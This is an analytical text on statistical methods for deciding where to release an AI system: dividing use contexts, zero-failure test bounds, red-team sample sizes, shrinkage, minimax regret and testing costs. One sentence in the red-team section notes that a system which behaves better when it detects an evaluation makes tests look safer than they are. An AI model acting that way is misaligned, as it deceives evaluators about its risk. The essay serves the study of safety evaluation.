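Whether to divide the records depends on what causes what. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts two medical examples. In the first, men recover more often than women and are less likely to receive a treatment, so the treatment looks useless overall although it helps both sexes. An assessor should divide the patients by sex, because the treatment does not affect a patient's sex. In the second, a contraceptive pill promotes blood clots through a chemical in the blood but also prevents pregnancy, which causes clots. To find the pill's overall effect, an assessor should not divide the women by whether they became pregnant, because preventing pregnancy is one of the ways the pill affects the risk of clots.

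A new model may or may not affect the usage mix. If customers' work was becoming harder anyway, the developer should compare the two models on the same mix, and by that comparison the new one is better. If the new model attracts the harder work, the extra failures are an effect of releasing it and belong in the assessment. The records could be identical in both cases, so no statistical analysis of them can show which is true. The developer could find out by giving the new model to a random half of its customers. Apart from chance, any difference in the mix between the two halves would then come from the model.

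Even when release does change the mix, the model's own failures are only part of the total. Suppose an office has 9,000 easy and 5,000 hard tasks a year and pays for a model to do 10,000 of them. With the old model, the staff do 4,000 of the hard tasks themselves. With the new one, they hand over all the hard tasks and do 4,000 easy ones, in which they make 4 errors. The result depends on how often the staff fail at hard tasks:

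| Failures per year | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| By the model | 59 | 204 |
| In total, if staff fail at 6% of hard tasks | 299 | 208 |
| In total, if staff fail at 2% of hard tasks | 139 | 208 |

The new model reduces total failures if the staff's failure rate on hard tasks is above about 3.7%. A regulator who saw only the model's records would count 145 extra failures either way.

The office whose staff fail at only 2% of hard tasks could also use the context rates to divide the work better. The new model fails at 4% of hard tasks, so the staff should do all of these if they have time and leave the easy ones to the model. Total failures would then fall to about 107.

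If nobody would otherwise have done the extra hard tasks, there are no human errors to subtract. Each task then has a 96% chance of success, so it is worth doing only if the harm from a failure is less than 24 times the benefit of a success. Either way, a cap meant to protect outsiders should apply to the yearly total, because the people harmed gain nothing from the tasks being difficult.

Context rates are the right figures for choosing who or what should do a given kind of work and for judging whether engineers have improved a model. The total shows whether a release will increase harm, if the assessor compares it with the harm that would occur without the release.

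### Small worlds

A finer division can reverse the comparison again. Suppose the developer divides the hard tasks into short and long ones:

| | Short hard tasks | Long hard tasks | All hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 2 of 200 (1%) | 48 of 800 (6%) | 50 of 1,000 (5%) |
| New model | 45 of 3,000 (1.5%) | 155 of 2,000 (7.75%) | 200 of 5,000 (4%) |

The old model is now better at both kinds of hard task. The new one had looked better only because more of its hard tasks were short. The new model still fails 204 of 10,000 tasks, since the value of a fixed option doesn't depend on how the tasks are divided into contexts. But each context's failure rate is itself an average over a mix of tasks, so comparing two models by those rates can mislead in the same way as comparing their overall rates.

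No assessor can keep dividing contexts until nothing relevant is left out. Savage illustrates this problem with two proverbs. "Look before you leap" would require a person to choose a single plan for her whole life, covering every possible event in detail. He calls this ridiculous, because nobody can plan even a picnic or a game of chess that way. "You can cross that bridge when you come to it" means dealing with one simple problem at a time. Savage calls the simplified setting of such a problem a small world. Its states partition the states of the "grand world", which leaves nothing out.

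His example is Jones, who can buy a sedan for $1,000, buy a convertible for the same price, or keep the money. How much Jones would enjoy the convertible depends on whether he gets a long holiday somewhere warm, and he will regret buying either car if someone in his family falls ill. The simplest analysis ignores these uncertainties and treats each choice as having a certain result.

The simpler analysis can rank the options wrongly. Suppose Jones pictures himself on holiday and values the convertible at 10 and the sedan at 8. If the convertible is worth only 5 without the holiday, and he has a 30% chance of going, its expected value is 6.5 and he should buy the sedan. This mistake cannot occur in Savage's formal account, because he defines preferences in the small world to match those in the grand world. A real assessor can make it, because she has to estimate the average value of each result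 without describing everything it depends on.

Even when the preferences match, the probabilities inferred from a person's choices may be wrong. Suppose Jones thinks a sunny year and a rainy year equally likely, and a convertible would be worth 10 to him in a sunny year and 2 in a rainy one. He would much rather have a ticket that wins the car in a sunny year than one that wins it in a rainy year. An observer who assumed the car was worth the same to him in either year would infer from his choices that he thought a sunny year five times as likely as a rainy one. If incidents cost a company more in some contexts than in others, a regulator could make a similar mistake by inferring the chance of an incident from what the company will pay to prevent it.

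Savage offered no rule for choosing the right level of detail, writing, "I am unable to formulate criteria for selecting these small worlds." He suspected that the choice was a matter of judgement and experience, and that nobody could state complete general principles for it. He added that everyone has practice in making this choice and that people largely agree on it.

*On the Foundations of Decision Theory* (Binmore, 2017) concludes that Savage meant his whole theory to apply only in small worlds. In Binmore's account, a person must first imagine all the evidence she might receive, ask herself what she would believe after each possibility, and revise her answers until they are consistent. Her beliefs form a single set of probabilities that she can update in the standard way only after she has done this. If something happens that she never considered, she has to redraw the list of possibilities,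 because updating the old probabilities is not enough. *Making decisions in large worlds* defines a large world as one in which nobody can work through every possibility in advance.

Binmore's reading claims more than the passage he cites. In that passage, Savage ridicules trying to plan a whole life in detail and then defends "Look before you leap" as the proper subject of his book. But Binmore's point about surprises doesn't depend on how one reads Savage, and it applies to general-purpose AI because users regularly find uses that the developer did not foresee. A developer's list of contexts is therefore a small world that the developer will have to revise.

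### Tests for a good division

Although Savage doubted that a complete rule exists, the examples suggest some tests that a useful division should pass.

The classes should call for different decisions, now or after a plausible change in use. Dividing tasks by the language of the request is not useful if the system should be released in every language. Dividing them into easy and hard tasks helps even under a single 1% limit. The old model would exceed that limit when hard tasks passed 18% of its use, and the new one when they passed 23%, so a regulator could monitor the share of hard tasks instead of waiting for failures to accumulate. Each class should also be uniform enough that a change in its mix of tasks would not reverse the decision, as happened when the developer separated short hard tasks from long ones.

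Someone must be able to recognise a task's class before the system acts. If a developer calls a task hard because the model needed several attempts, it can't use that label to decide whether to accept the task. The label also depends on the model, so a better model might turn some hard tasks into easy ones and make comparisons between the models meaningless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar problem in medicine. Doctors raise the dose of a drug until it works, so the patients who respond least receive the most, and higher doses appear to have weaker effects. A developer should define classes by features that exist before the model responds, such as the length of the documents or the tools the user asks for.

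The developer should also fix the classes before it sees the results, because moving a boundary can lower the failure rate in every class without making anything safer. Suppose that 5 of the old model's 9 failures on easy tasks came from the 1,000 most difficult of those tasks. If the developer reclassifies these 1,000 as hard, the failure rate falls from 0.1% to 0.05% on easy tasks and from 5% to 2.75% on hard tasks, but the total is still 59 failures. Pearl calls this the Will Rogers phenomenon, after a joke attributed to the comedian that people who left Oklahoma for California raised the average intelligence of both states. It also occurs in medicine, where better detection moves mildly ill people from the healthy group to the sick group and makes both groups seem to live longer.

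A developer that tries many divisions can also find a favourable one by chance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports simulations in which a reversal occurred in at most about 3% of cases for any one division. If the chance were 2% and the developer tried 50 independent divisions, it would have a 64% chance of finding at least one reversal. Savage notes that statisticians want researchers to settle an experiment's design and analysis together, before collecting any data. The same practice would suit release assessments.

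Finally, the division needs a default for uses that nobody foresaw. Dietrich (2018), in *Savage's Theorem Under Changing Awareness*, distinguishes two ways a list of possibilities can fall short. A planner choosing a site for a nuclear power plant on an island has too coarse a list if she thinks of a tsunami but not of the direction it might come from, and an incomplete list if she doesn't think of a tsunami at all. Dividing the listed possibilities more finely corrects a coarse list, but it doesn't add a possibility she never thought of.

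Existing estimates are of little help in judging how common a newly noticed use is. Under Dietrich's rules, the old classes keep their relative probabilities when a new one appears. If a new context takes 10% of use, an earlier split of 90% and 10% becomes 81% and 9%. The rules do not determine how large the new class is. Binmore proposes using the old classes to set lower and upper limits on the probability of a newly noticed possibility. If half of all tasks are hard and the developer realises that some of the hard ones involve controlling laboratory equipment, it knows only that these make up between 0% and 50% of use.

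A class for "all other uses" makes the division complete, but the developer still lacks a reliable estimate of their risk and has to decide in advance how to treat them, for instance by refusing them or requiring human approval. Refusing them all rules out many uses if the class is large. If the class keeps growing, the list of contexts is probably out of date. The developer can then add contexts without defeating the purpose of fixing them in advance, as long as it judges each revised list on records collected after the revision.

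## Estimation error in small contexts

In the comparisons of the old and new models, the observed failure rates were treated as exact. But a developer has a limited number of tests, and the more contexts it divides them among, the less certain its estimate for each context. The problem is greatest for serious failures, because they are rare and a small set of tests will usually contain none.

### Tests without a failure

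If a system fails each test with probability p, and the tests are independent, the chance that it passes all n of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. Suppose it does pass them all. A tester can then rule out, with 95% confidence, every failure rate that would have produced such a clean result less than 5% of the time. The highest rate left is

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 ÷ n

Statisticians know this approximation as the rule of three. After 3,000 tests without a failure, the upper bound is 0.1%.

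Now suppose the 3,000 tests are split evenly across ten contexts, with 300 in each. The tester can then show only that the failure rate in each context is at most 1%, and each of these bounds has a 5% risk of being wrong. To be 95% confident that all ten bounds hold, the tester can allow each only a 0.5% risk, which raises the bounds to about 1.75%. Lowering all ten bounds to 0.1% at this confidence would take about 5,300 clean tests in each context, or 53,000 in total.

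The pooled bound of 0.1% is correct, but only for the mix of tasks in the tests. The system might fail 1% of the time in one context and never in the other nine, which gives an average of 0.1%. If that context then grew from a tenth of use to half, the overall failure rate would rise to 0.5%, although the system had not changed. The separate bounds hold for any usage mix, because if the system fails no more than 1.75% of the time in each context, it also fails no more than 1.75% of the time overall.

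A regulator that caps the risk of the whole system can therefore use the tighter pooled bound, as long as the tests match the usage mix and the mix stays stable. A developer that wants to open some contexts and close others needs a separate bound for each context, and these bounds are looser.

### How many clean tests justify a release

A 95% confidence level is a convention that doesn't depend on how bad a mistaken release would be. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) derives the number of tests from how bad each of the two possible mistakes would be. Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system behave harmfully. Kaur compares the hypothesis that these attempts succeed at an elevated rate p with the hypothesis that they succeed at an acceptable rate of p/2.

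The calculation needs two further inputs. The loss ratio L is the cost of releasing an unsafe system divided by the cost of needlessly delaying a safe one. The prior odds O are the odds, before testing, that the rate is elevated. A developer that wants to minimise its expected loss should release the system only if the odds after testing are at most 1 to L. The tests must therefore multiply the prior odds by a factor no larger than

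τ = 1 ÷ (L × O)

Each clean test multiplies the odds by (1 − p) ÷ (1 − p/2), so the number of clean tests must be at least

n = ln τ ÷ ln[(1 − p) ÷ (1 − p/2)]

If an unsafe release would cost 100 times as much as a delay and the prior odds are even, the tests must cut the odds a hundredfold. Kaur gives these figures:

| Elevated rate | Acceptable rate | Clean tests needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 915 |
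| 0.1% | 0.05% | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 0.005% | 92,097 |

The plain zero-failure formula gives a much lower figure for the 1% rate. A system that fails 1% of the time has less than a 1 in 100 chance of passing 459 tests, since 0.99⁴⁵⁹ is just under 0.01. But this calculation in effect compares the system with one that never fails, which would be certain to pass. Kaur compares it with a system that fails 0.5% of the time and would often fail one of 459 tests too. Each clean test then provides only about half as much evidence, so the developer needs about twice as many. (Kaur also gives a figure of 458, but for tests that cut the odds only tenfold.)

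Kaur's comparison also shows why a release rule should not require zero failures. A system with the acceptable failure rate of 0.5% would pass all 915 tests only about 1% of the time, so nearly every such system would be rejected. The developer can allow for failures by running more tests. Each failure doubles the odds that the rate is elevated, and about 138 additional passes offset it. 3,000 tests with 15 failures are therefore slightly stronger evidence for the acceptable rate than 915 tests with none.

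The number of clean tests required depends much more on the failure rate than on the loss ratio. At a failure rate of 1%, raising the loss ratio from 100 to 10,000 only doubles the number, to 1,829, whereas cutting the failure rate tenfold requires ten times as many tests. Prior odds also affect the number, which falls from 915 to 478 if the developer starts with a 10% chance that the rate is elevated instead of 50%. In a small context, much of the case for release may therefore rest on the developer's prior beliefs, which usually come from experience in other contexts.

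For very rare failures, no practical number of tests is enough. Kaur assumes that a tester could run at most 100,000 tests, and finds that a clean result could then halve the odds that the failure rate is elevated only if the elevated rate was above about 1.4 in 100,000. Dividing those tests among ten contexts would raise the limit to about 1.4 in 10,000 for each. The largest of the eight test suites Kaur examined has 2,100 items.

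### What counts as one test

These figures assume independent tests, but developers often produce many test prompts by rewording a few templates. A system that refuses one version will probably refuse the others, so the repeated versions add little information. Kaur applies a standard correction that divides the number of tests by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, and 300 tests provide about as much information as 88 independent ones. The upper bound for a context with 300 clean tests would then be roughly 3.4% instead of 1%. Kaur treats this correction as an approximation and recommends a statistical model of the dependence for published bounds.

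Testers can also lose information by counting prompts instead of responses. In Kaur's example, Anthropic reported that its Claude 2 model gave a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal on 4 of 328 prompts. It had sampled five responses to each prompt but didn't report what share of the 1,640 responses were harmful, which is the rate that matters to users because they receive individual responses.

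A small context may need better tests more than additional ones. Suppose, as Kaur does for illustration, that a skilled team would succeed in 90% of its campaigns to misuse an unsafe system and 10% of its campaigns against an acceptable one. One failed campaign would then cut the odds that the system is unsafe by a factor of nine. A fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 clean results to provide as much evidence when the elevated rate is 0.1%. A hundred related prompts within one campaign still count as one test, because the team chooses each prompt based on what happened with the last. The tester must also measure the team's success rate on a system known to be unsafe, and the test will make a system look safer than it is if the system behaves better when it detects an evaluation.

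Test prompts also may not resemble real use. Kaur compared two widely used collections of harmful requests with 9,089 requests from real users. By two measures of similarity, the test prompts resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled the users' requests. This is a weaker criticism of the tests than it appears, because they imitate attackers and most users are not attackers. A comparison with real attacks would be fairer, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of them.

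### Why contexts that look safe are less safe than they look

Uncertain estimates also produce a bias when a developer uses them to choose contexts. Suppose ten contexts all have a true additional harm of 6, and the estimates have a standard error (the typical size of their errors) of 8. The lowest of the ten estimates will be about −6 on average, which would mean that the system does less harm in that context than whatever people used before. Each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low before the developer compares them, but the lowest one is probably too low.

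The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in a 2006 paper. Someone who chooses the option with the best estimate should expect to be disappointed, even if every estimate is unbiased. The effect grows with the number of options and the uncertainty of the estimates, and dividing a system's uses more finely increases both.

In a more realistic example, true harm varies across contexts, following a normal distribution with a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 4. The estimates again have a standard error of 8. Every context is equally common and brings a benefit of 10, so release is worthwhile wherever the true harm is below 10. If the developer releases the system wherever the estimate is below 10, about two-thirds of contexts pass. In those contexts, the estimated harm averages 1.2, but the true harm averages 5.0.

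The developer also closes many contexts that it should have left open. Its results, averaged over all contexts, are worse than if it had done no tests:

| How the developer decides | Average net benefit |
|---|---|
| Releases everything | 4.00 |
| Decides separately on raw estimates | 3.34 |
| Decides separately with exact knowledge | 4.33 |

This result does not contradict London and Mohseni's theorem on refining options, which shows a gain from replacing an option with narrower versions. The proof relies on the agent's valuations of those narrower versions, and raw estimates are not reliable enough for that use. They can pass the check suggested by the Refinement Reflection Principle because their errors cancel out when the developer averages over every context, but the errors no longer cancel once the developer selects contexts by their estimates. In this example, contexts with an estimate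 of −4 have an average true harm of 4, while those with an estimate of 12 have an average true harm of 7.2.

### Moving each estimate towards the average

The remedy is shrinkage, which moves each context's own estimate part of the way towards the average of all contexts. The standard formula is

w = spread² ÷ (spread² + standard error²)

shrunken estimate = average + w × (raw estimate − average)

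The spread is the standard deviation of the true harms, and w is the weight given to a context's own data. With a spread of 4 and a standard error of 8, w is 16 ÷ (16 + 64) = 0.2. A raw estimate of 12 then becomes 6 + 0.2 × (12 − 6) = 7.2. If the limit is 10, the context fails on its raw estimate but passes after shrinkage.

Shrinkage can also block release in a context that looked safe. If the average harm were 14, a raw estimate of 4 would shrink to 12 and exceed the same limit. It is more likely that one good result from a generally dangerous system is luck than that one bad result from a generally safe system reflects a real danger.

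In the example with an average of 6, deciding on shrunken estimates brings an average net benefit of 4.01, compared with 3.34 for raw estimates and 4.00 for releasing everything. With shrunken estimates, the developer closes a context only if its raw estimate is above 26, which happens in about one case in 80. With data this poor, the developer can gain little from separate decisions, however it makes them. Decisions on raw estimates would match releasing everything only if the standard error fell to about 3.5, which would take roughly five times as many tests. With that many tests, decisions on shrunken estimates would bring an average net benefit of 4.13.

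A context with fewer tests has a larger standard error, so its estimate moves further towards the average. If a context had enough data to reduce its standard error to 2, the weight would be 0.8 and a raw estimate of 12 would become 10.8, still above the limit. The method therefore treats large contexts almost separately and small ones almost as a group, and nobody has to set a cutoff between the two.

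The same correction applies to a shared risk budget, because a developer that ranks contexts by benefit per unit of estimated risk will tend to favour those whose risk it has underestimated. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (Opocher, 2026) describes a similar result by Yamin about dividing a fixed sum among poor households. If a planner treats noisy estimates of each household's need as exact, some other rule does at least as well in every case and better in some. Yamin proposes an allocation based on shrunken estimates, which performed considerably better in simulations.

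### When shrinkage hides a dangerous context

The formula works if the true harms cluster around the average in the assumed way. If one context is unlike the rest, the formula can hide its danger. Suppose a context for laboratory advice has a true harm of 30. Its raw estimate has a 0.6% chance of falling below the limit of 10. After shrinkage, the context passes if its raw estimate is below 26, which has a 31% chance of happening.

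A harm of 30 is six standard deviations above the average, so it would almost never occur if the assumed distribution were right. The developer can look for raw estimates that are too far from the average to fit the assumption, but noisy data make this check weak. Even if all ten contexts were ordinary, at least one would have a raw estimate of 25 or more about 16% of the time. An estimate of 25 therefore doesn't show that a context is an outlier, but it shrinks to 9.8 and the context passes.

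Rare failures are even harder to detect. If a developer runs 20 tests in the laboratory context and sees no failures, the shrunken estimate will be close to the low average of the other contexts. But a system that failed 10% of the time would still pass all 20 tests about one time in eight, so the low estimate mostly reflects the assumption that the laboratory context resembles the others.

The developer also has to estimate the spread. It can subtract the error variance from the variance of the raw estimates, which here gives 80 − 64 = 16, or a spread of 4. With only ten contexts, however, the observed variance could easily be 38 higher or lower by chance, so the true spread might be anything from 0 to about 7, and the appropriate weight anything from 0 to 0.46.

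Knowing how the harm arises is therefore important in deciding which contexts to group. A developer has good reason to combine data from letter drafting and report drafting, where similar mistakes have similar consequences, but little reason to include laboratory advice, where a mistake or a malicious user could do a different kind of harm. When the developer can't find enough similar contexts, it should keep the raw estimate with its wide margin of error and gather more evidence, whatever the tests cost.

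### Merging contexts to average out errors

Some assessors may prefer to merge contexts completely. Spiegler and Waizmann (2026), in *Cross-Validation Equilibrium*, study a machine-learning program that must choose between a fine and a coarse partition. Cross-validation means judging a model by how well it predicts data it was not fitted to. In their game-theory setting, the program predicts what another player will do, but an assessor estimating failure rates faces the same choice between partitions.

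For two equally common classes with true rates x₁ and x₂ and estimation errors ε₁ and ε₂, the program prefers the coarse partition when

(ε₁ − ε₂)² > (x₁ − x₂)²

In other words, it merges the classes when their errors differ by more than their true values do. Suppose two contexts have true failure rates of 4% and 6%, but a developer estimates them at 5% and 4%. The errors are +1 and −2 percentage points, so they differ by 3, while the true rates differ by only 2. Separate estimates give an average squared error of 2.5. Merging the contexts gives an estimate of 4.5% for both and an average squared error of 1.25. It also avoids ranking the more dangerous context as the safer one.

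A developer cannot apply this condition directly because it doesn't know the true rates. Spiegler and Waizmann's program in effect averages its results over many sets of fresh data, whereas a developer may have only one small set for each context. More accurate estimates can also lead to a worse release decision. Suppose the estimates for the same two contexts had been 1% and 7%. Merging them would give 4% for both and reduce the average squared error from 5 to 2. But with a limit of 5%, a developer using the separate estimates would correctly release only in the first context, while one using the merged estimate would also release in the second, where the true failure rate is 6%.

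### Minimax regret

Shrinkage requires an estimate of the spread and some confidence in the shape of the distribution. Economists have studied decisions under weaker assumptions. They usually consider a planner who has experimental results for several classes of people and must choose which classes receive a new treatment. A developer deciding where to release a system faces a similar problem, with contexts in place of classes.

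These economists judge a decision rule by its regret, which is the value of the best choice given the truth, minus the average value of the rule's choices over all the test results that might occur. Under the minimax regret criterion, which Savage proposed in 1951, the best rule is the one with the smallest worst-case regret.

Suppose a rule releases the system in a context if the estimated net benefit there is positive, and the estimate has a standard error of 8. If the true net benefit is 1, the rule wrongly withholds the system about 45% of the time, but each mistake loses only 1, so the regret, or average loss from mistakes, is 0.45. If the true net benefit is 20, a mistake loses 20 but occurs only 0.6% of the time, so the regret is 0.12. Regret is highest, at 1.36, when the true net benefit is about 6 or −6 and the rule is wrong about 23% of the time.

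In *Statistical Decision Theory for Treatment Choice*, Manski contrasts minimax regret with maximin, which chooses the rule with the best worst-case outcome. If a new treatment might be worse than the existing one, a maximin planner never adopts it, whatever the experiment shows. A maximin regulator would likewise refuse every system that might do net harm. Minimax regret also counts the benefit lost by refusing a good system, so the regulator has a reason to use the test results.

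### When separate rules are better

Manski (2004), in *Statistical Treatment Rules for Heterogeneous Populations*, compared rules that choose the treatment with the better experimental results, either for each class of the population separately or for several classes together. A single decision for everyone will be wrong for some classes even with unlimited data, but separate decisions rest on smaller samples and so are more often wrong by chance. Manski derived sample sizes above which finer classes are certain to give a lower maximum regret.

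These sample sizes can be small. Opocher's form of the condition is easy to apply to two classes with the same number of people in each treatment group. If the classes are equally common, one person per treatment in each class is enough. That number rises to 19 if the smaller class makes up 10% of the population, and to 1,840 if it makes up 1%. A rare class needs more data because ignoring it can cause only a limited overall loss.

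The sample sizes are small because the worst case for a single decision covering both classes is extreme: a treatment that helps one class as much as possible and harms the other equally. A planner who knew that the classes were similar would have less reason to separate them. The result also assumes that outcomes fall within a known range. Widening the range doesn't change the sample sizes, because both kinds of error grow with it, but it increases the remaining regret. If a possible catastrophe makes the range very wide, a rule can satisfy Manski's condition and still risk an enormous loss.

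Stoye (2009), in *Minimax regret treatment choice with finite samples*, calculated the exact minimax-regret rule instead of a bound. If the planner assumes no link between the classes, the rule treats each one separately, however small the samples are. Results from one class don't help with decisions about another because the worst case is taken over every possible pattern of differences between them.

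When the classes are very fine, the rule can end up ignoring the experiment. If the planner classifies people by a measurement so precise that no two have the same value, the experiment contains nobody exactly like the next person. If the planner also doesn't know how well either treatment works, the rule assigns one by coin toss. Likewise, a developer that treated every differently worded request as a separate context would have to ignore all its tests. This result is better understood as an argument against assuming no link between contexts, since contexts that share a model are likely to share some of its weaknesses, although Manski lists it among the arguments against minimax regret.

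Lim and Park (2026), in *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions*, raise a different objection, using an example that Stoye had discussed. In an experiment, 1,000 people received one treatment and 55% recovered, while 100 received another and 99% recovered. Stoye's rule subtracts 50% from each treatment's recovery rate and multiplies the result by the number of people treated. This gives 50 for the first treatment and 49 for the second, so the rule selects the first despite its much lower recovery rate.

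Lim and Park explain that the rule is designed for a worst case in which the treatments differ by only about 2.3 percentage points. The observed difference is 44 points, with a standard error of about 2. A planner who had committed to the rule would want to abandon it after seeing such results. The problem doesn't arise when equal numbers of people receive each treatment, because the rule then selects the one with the higher success rate. But a developer often has far more data on an old model than on the new one that might replace it.

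### Between pooling and separation

Pooling can become worthwhile when the planner knows a limit on how much the classes differ. In *Minimax regret treatment choice with covariates or with limited validity of experiments*, Stoye (2012) considers classes whose effect on outcomes has a known bound. If the bound is small enough, the minimax-regret rule combines the data and makes one decision for everyone. If the bound is large enough, the rule still treats each class separately.

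Ishihara and Kurisu (2022), in *Shrinkage Methods for Treatment Choice*, examine the cases in between, where the exact rule is unknown. They assume that no class differs from the average by more than an amount κ. Their rule is to move each class's estimate towards the average and treat the class if the result is positive. They choose the weights that minimise an upper limit on the maximum regret, which is much easier to calculate than the maximum regret itself.

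When the standard errors are equal and there are very many classes, Ishihara and Kurisu prove that shrinkage has a lower maximum regret than either pooling or separate rules if κ, the largest difference from the average, is between 0.34 and 0.75 standard errors. With a standard error of 8, that range is 2.7 to 6. The range is narrower when there are fewer classes. For a developer with ten or fewer contexts, the proof no longer guarantees that shrinkage beats both alternatives, though it still may.

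When there are many contexts and some may differ from the average by more than 0.75 standard errors, Ishihara and Kurisu's rule doesn't shrink the estimates toward the average at all. In the earlier example, about 13% of contexts differ from the average by more than 6, which is 0.75 standard errors, so the rule would use raw estimates where the standard formula gives them a weight of only 0.2. The standard formula does best on average if the developer is right about the distribution of harms. Ishihara and Kurisu's rule protects against the least favourable pattern of differences, which lowers the average net benefit in this example from 4.01 to 3.34.

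Both methods require the developer to judge how different the contexts could be. Ishihara and Kurisu cite earlier work showing that, in related problems, the data alone cannot settle a bound on this difference. If the developer sets κ too low, the guarantee weakens. For example, assuming a largest difference of 4 when it is really 8 could make the maximum regret up to three times that of separate rules. If the developer sets κ too high, and the standard errors are similar, the maximum regret is no greater than with separate rules. A developer that suspects one context is much more dangerous than the others should therefore assume large differences, even though it will also close some safe contexts because of chance errors in their estimates.

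## What finer assessment costs and when to stop

More tests would reduce the errors in small contexts, but they take money and time. Each added context also needs experts to define it, safeguards to enforce it, and users who understand where it ends. A finer division can therefore improve decisions, but not by enough to justify the added expense, delay and work.

### The price of one more context

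The cost of a test depends mostly on how long the task is. *Risky-Bench* (2026) tested the safety of seven AI agents in everyday assistance, with about 1,000 tasks per agent, and estimated the cost at $50 to $500 per agent, or at most about 50 cents a task. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), which compares agents on nine benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), cost about $40,000 for 21,730 runs, or $1.84 a run. It puts the cost of one evaluation on PaperBench, where an agent has to reproduce 20 research papers, at about $9,500, or $475 a paper.

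In the earlier example of ten contexts, a tester needed about 5,300 clean tests in each to show a failure rate of at most 0.1%. At these prices, one context would cost:

| Kind of task | Price per test | 5,300 tests |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday assistance | $0.05 to $0.50 | $265 to $2,650 |
| Mixed agent tasks | $1.84 | about $9,800 |
| Reproducing a research paper | $475 | about $2.5 million |

PaperBench measures skill rather than harm, but a developer using such long tasks to test any context would face similar prices. Repeating each test to check reliability multiplies the cost. Hugging Face cites an agent benchmark on which success fell from 60% in a single run to 25% when the agent had to succeed in all eight runs. Running every test on the Leaderboard eight times would cost roughly $320,000.

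Developers also test many versions of a system before release. According to *EarlyEval* (2026), one pass through SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults, costs several hundred dollars, and one pass through a related benchmark that includes images costs up to about $2,200. Development can involve dozens of passes. *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates that thorough and timely evaluation costs perhaps millions of dollars a year.

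These sums are small for a company that spends $50 million to $100 million on training a model. They are large for university groups, journalists and government institutes, so the price of tests limits outside checks more than the developer's own. The Leaderboard left one model out of a web-browsing benchmark because the run was expected to cost about $20,000. Hugging Face points out that a developer, a university, an auditor and a journalist often each pay for nearly the same runs. If they shared detailed results, the same money would cover more contexts.

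Experts' time adds to the cost. RE-Bench, which the evaluation organisation METR built to compare AI agents with human researchers, required 71 attempts by experts, of up to eight hours each. Enforcement is a running cost, because the developer has to sort requests or check identities for as long as it keeps a context separate.

Most testing costs are paid once, but the gains in the two-context example recur with each use. If one unit of benefit is worth a cent and each distinction costs $10,000 to draw, separating A from B gains 7.2 cents per use and pays for itself after about 139,000 uses. A distinction that gains 0.25 cents per use takes 4 million uses to do so. Fine distinctions between contexts therefore suit widely used systems better than specialised ones.

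### Refining until the gain no longer covers the cost

London and Mohseni consider an agent who refines her options one step at a time and pays a fixed cost c for each step. Write Δᵢ for the expected gain from step i, with the first step numbered 0. They assume vanishing returns, meaning that each expected gain is smaller than the one before and that the gains approach zero. Their theorem on when to stop is Theorem 14 in an earlier version of the paper and Theorem 7 in a later one. If c is greater than Δ₀, the agent should act at once. Otherwise she should make every refinement whose expected gain is at least c:

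t* = the largest t for which Δₜ ≥ c

net gain = (Δ₀ − c) + (Δ₁ − c) + … + (Δₜ* − c)

Every step up to t* gains at least as much as it costs, but the gains keep falling, so every later step is a net loss.

In the two-context example, separating A from B gains 7.2. If the harm in B is equally likely to be 5 or 175, finding out which it is would gain another 0.25. At a cost of 1 per step, the developer should separate the contexts but not study B, for a net gain of 6.2.

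The earlier version of the proof leaves out one refinement. It has the agent refine exactly t* times, but t* is 0 in this example because the numbering starts at zero, so the developer would make no distinction and gain nothing. The later version corrects this by including refinements 0 to t*, which gives 6.2.

The theorem determines when to stop along a given sequence of refinements, but not which sequence to follow. Suppose the developer studies B first, while still making one decision for the whole system. The study gains 3.85, and separating the contexts afterwards gains 3.6. Each step gains more than it costs, and the second gains less than the first, so a developer following the rule takes both steps, for a net gain of 5.45. The developer does better by separating the contexts first, because that distinction is more valuable and makes the study unnecessary.

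The 0.25 also assumes that the study is always right. If it is right only 90% of the time and finds the lower harm, releasing the system in B has an expected net benefit of 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 165 = −12 per use. The developer should then keep B closed whatever the result, so the study is worth nothing. A further test is worth running only if some result would change the decision. Here that requires accuracy above about 97%, and at 99% the study is worth 0.165.

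Delay can also cancel the gain. Suppose the system will be useful for one year and the developer holds back the whole release until the study of B is finished. Even a free study is then a net loss if it takes more than about 12 days. For comparison, *DecisionBench* (2026) took 11 days to run its 165 combinations of model, benchmark and test condition, although its tasks cost only 7 to 21 cents each on average. A developer that can separate the contexts can avoid most of this loss by releasing the system in A while it studies B.

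### When the first distinction shows nothing

London and Mohseni assume vanishing returns rather than deriving them from their other conditions. Theorem 11 implies that a refinement has a positive expected gain, but a later refinement may gain more than an earlier one.

Suppose an agent edits company records, using either an old or a new version of a database tool. The records are in either an old or a new format, and the agent corrupts them when the versions don't match. All four combinations are equally common, with these net benefits per use:

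| | Old format | New format | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old tool | 9 | −7 | 1 |
| New tool | −7 | 9 | 1 |
| Average | 1 | 1 | 1 |

An assessor who separates the uses by tool finds an average net benefit of 1 in each class, so the developer releases the system in both and gains nothing from the distinction. Separating them by format has the same result. If the assessor makes both distinctions, the developer can exclude the mismatches, which raises the average net benefit from 1 to 4.5. If each distinction costs 1, making both yields a net gain of 1.5, but an assessor who judges them one at a time will make neither.

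An assessor can address this by treating distinctions that may matter only together as a single refinement, which here costs 2 and gains 3.5. She cannot try every combination, since ten yes-or-no distinctions define 1,024 classes, so she needs some idea of how harm arises to choose which combinations to test.

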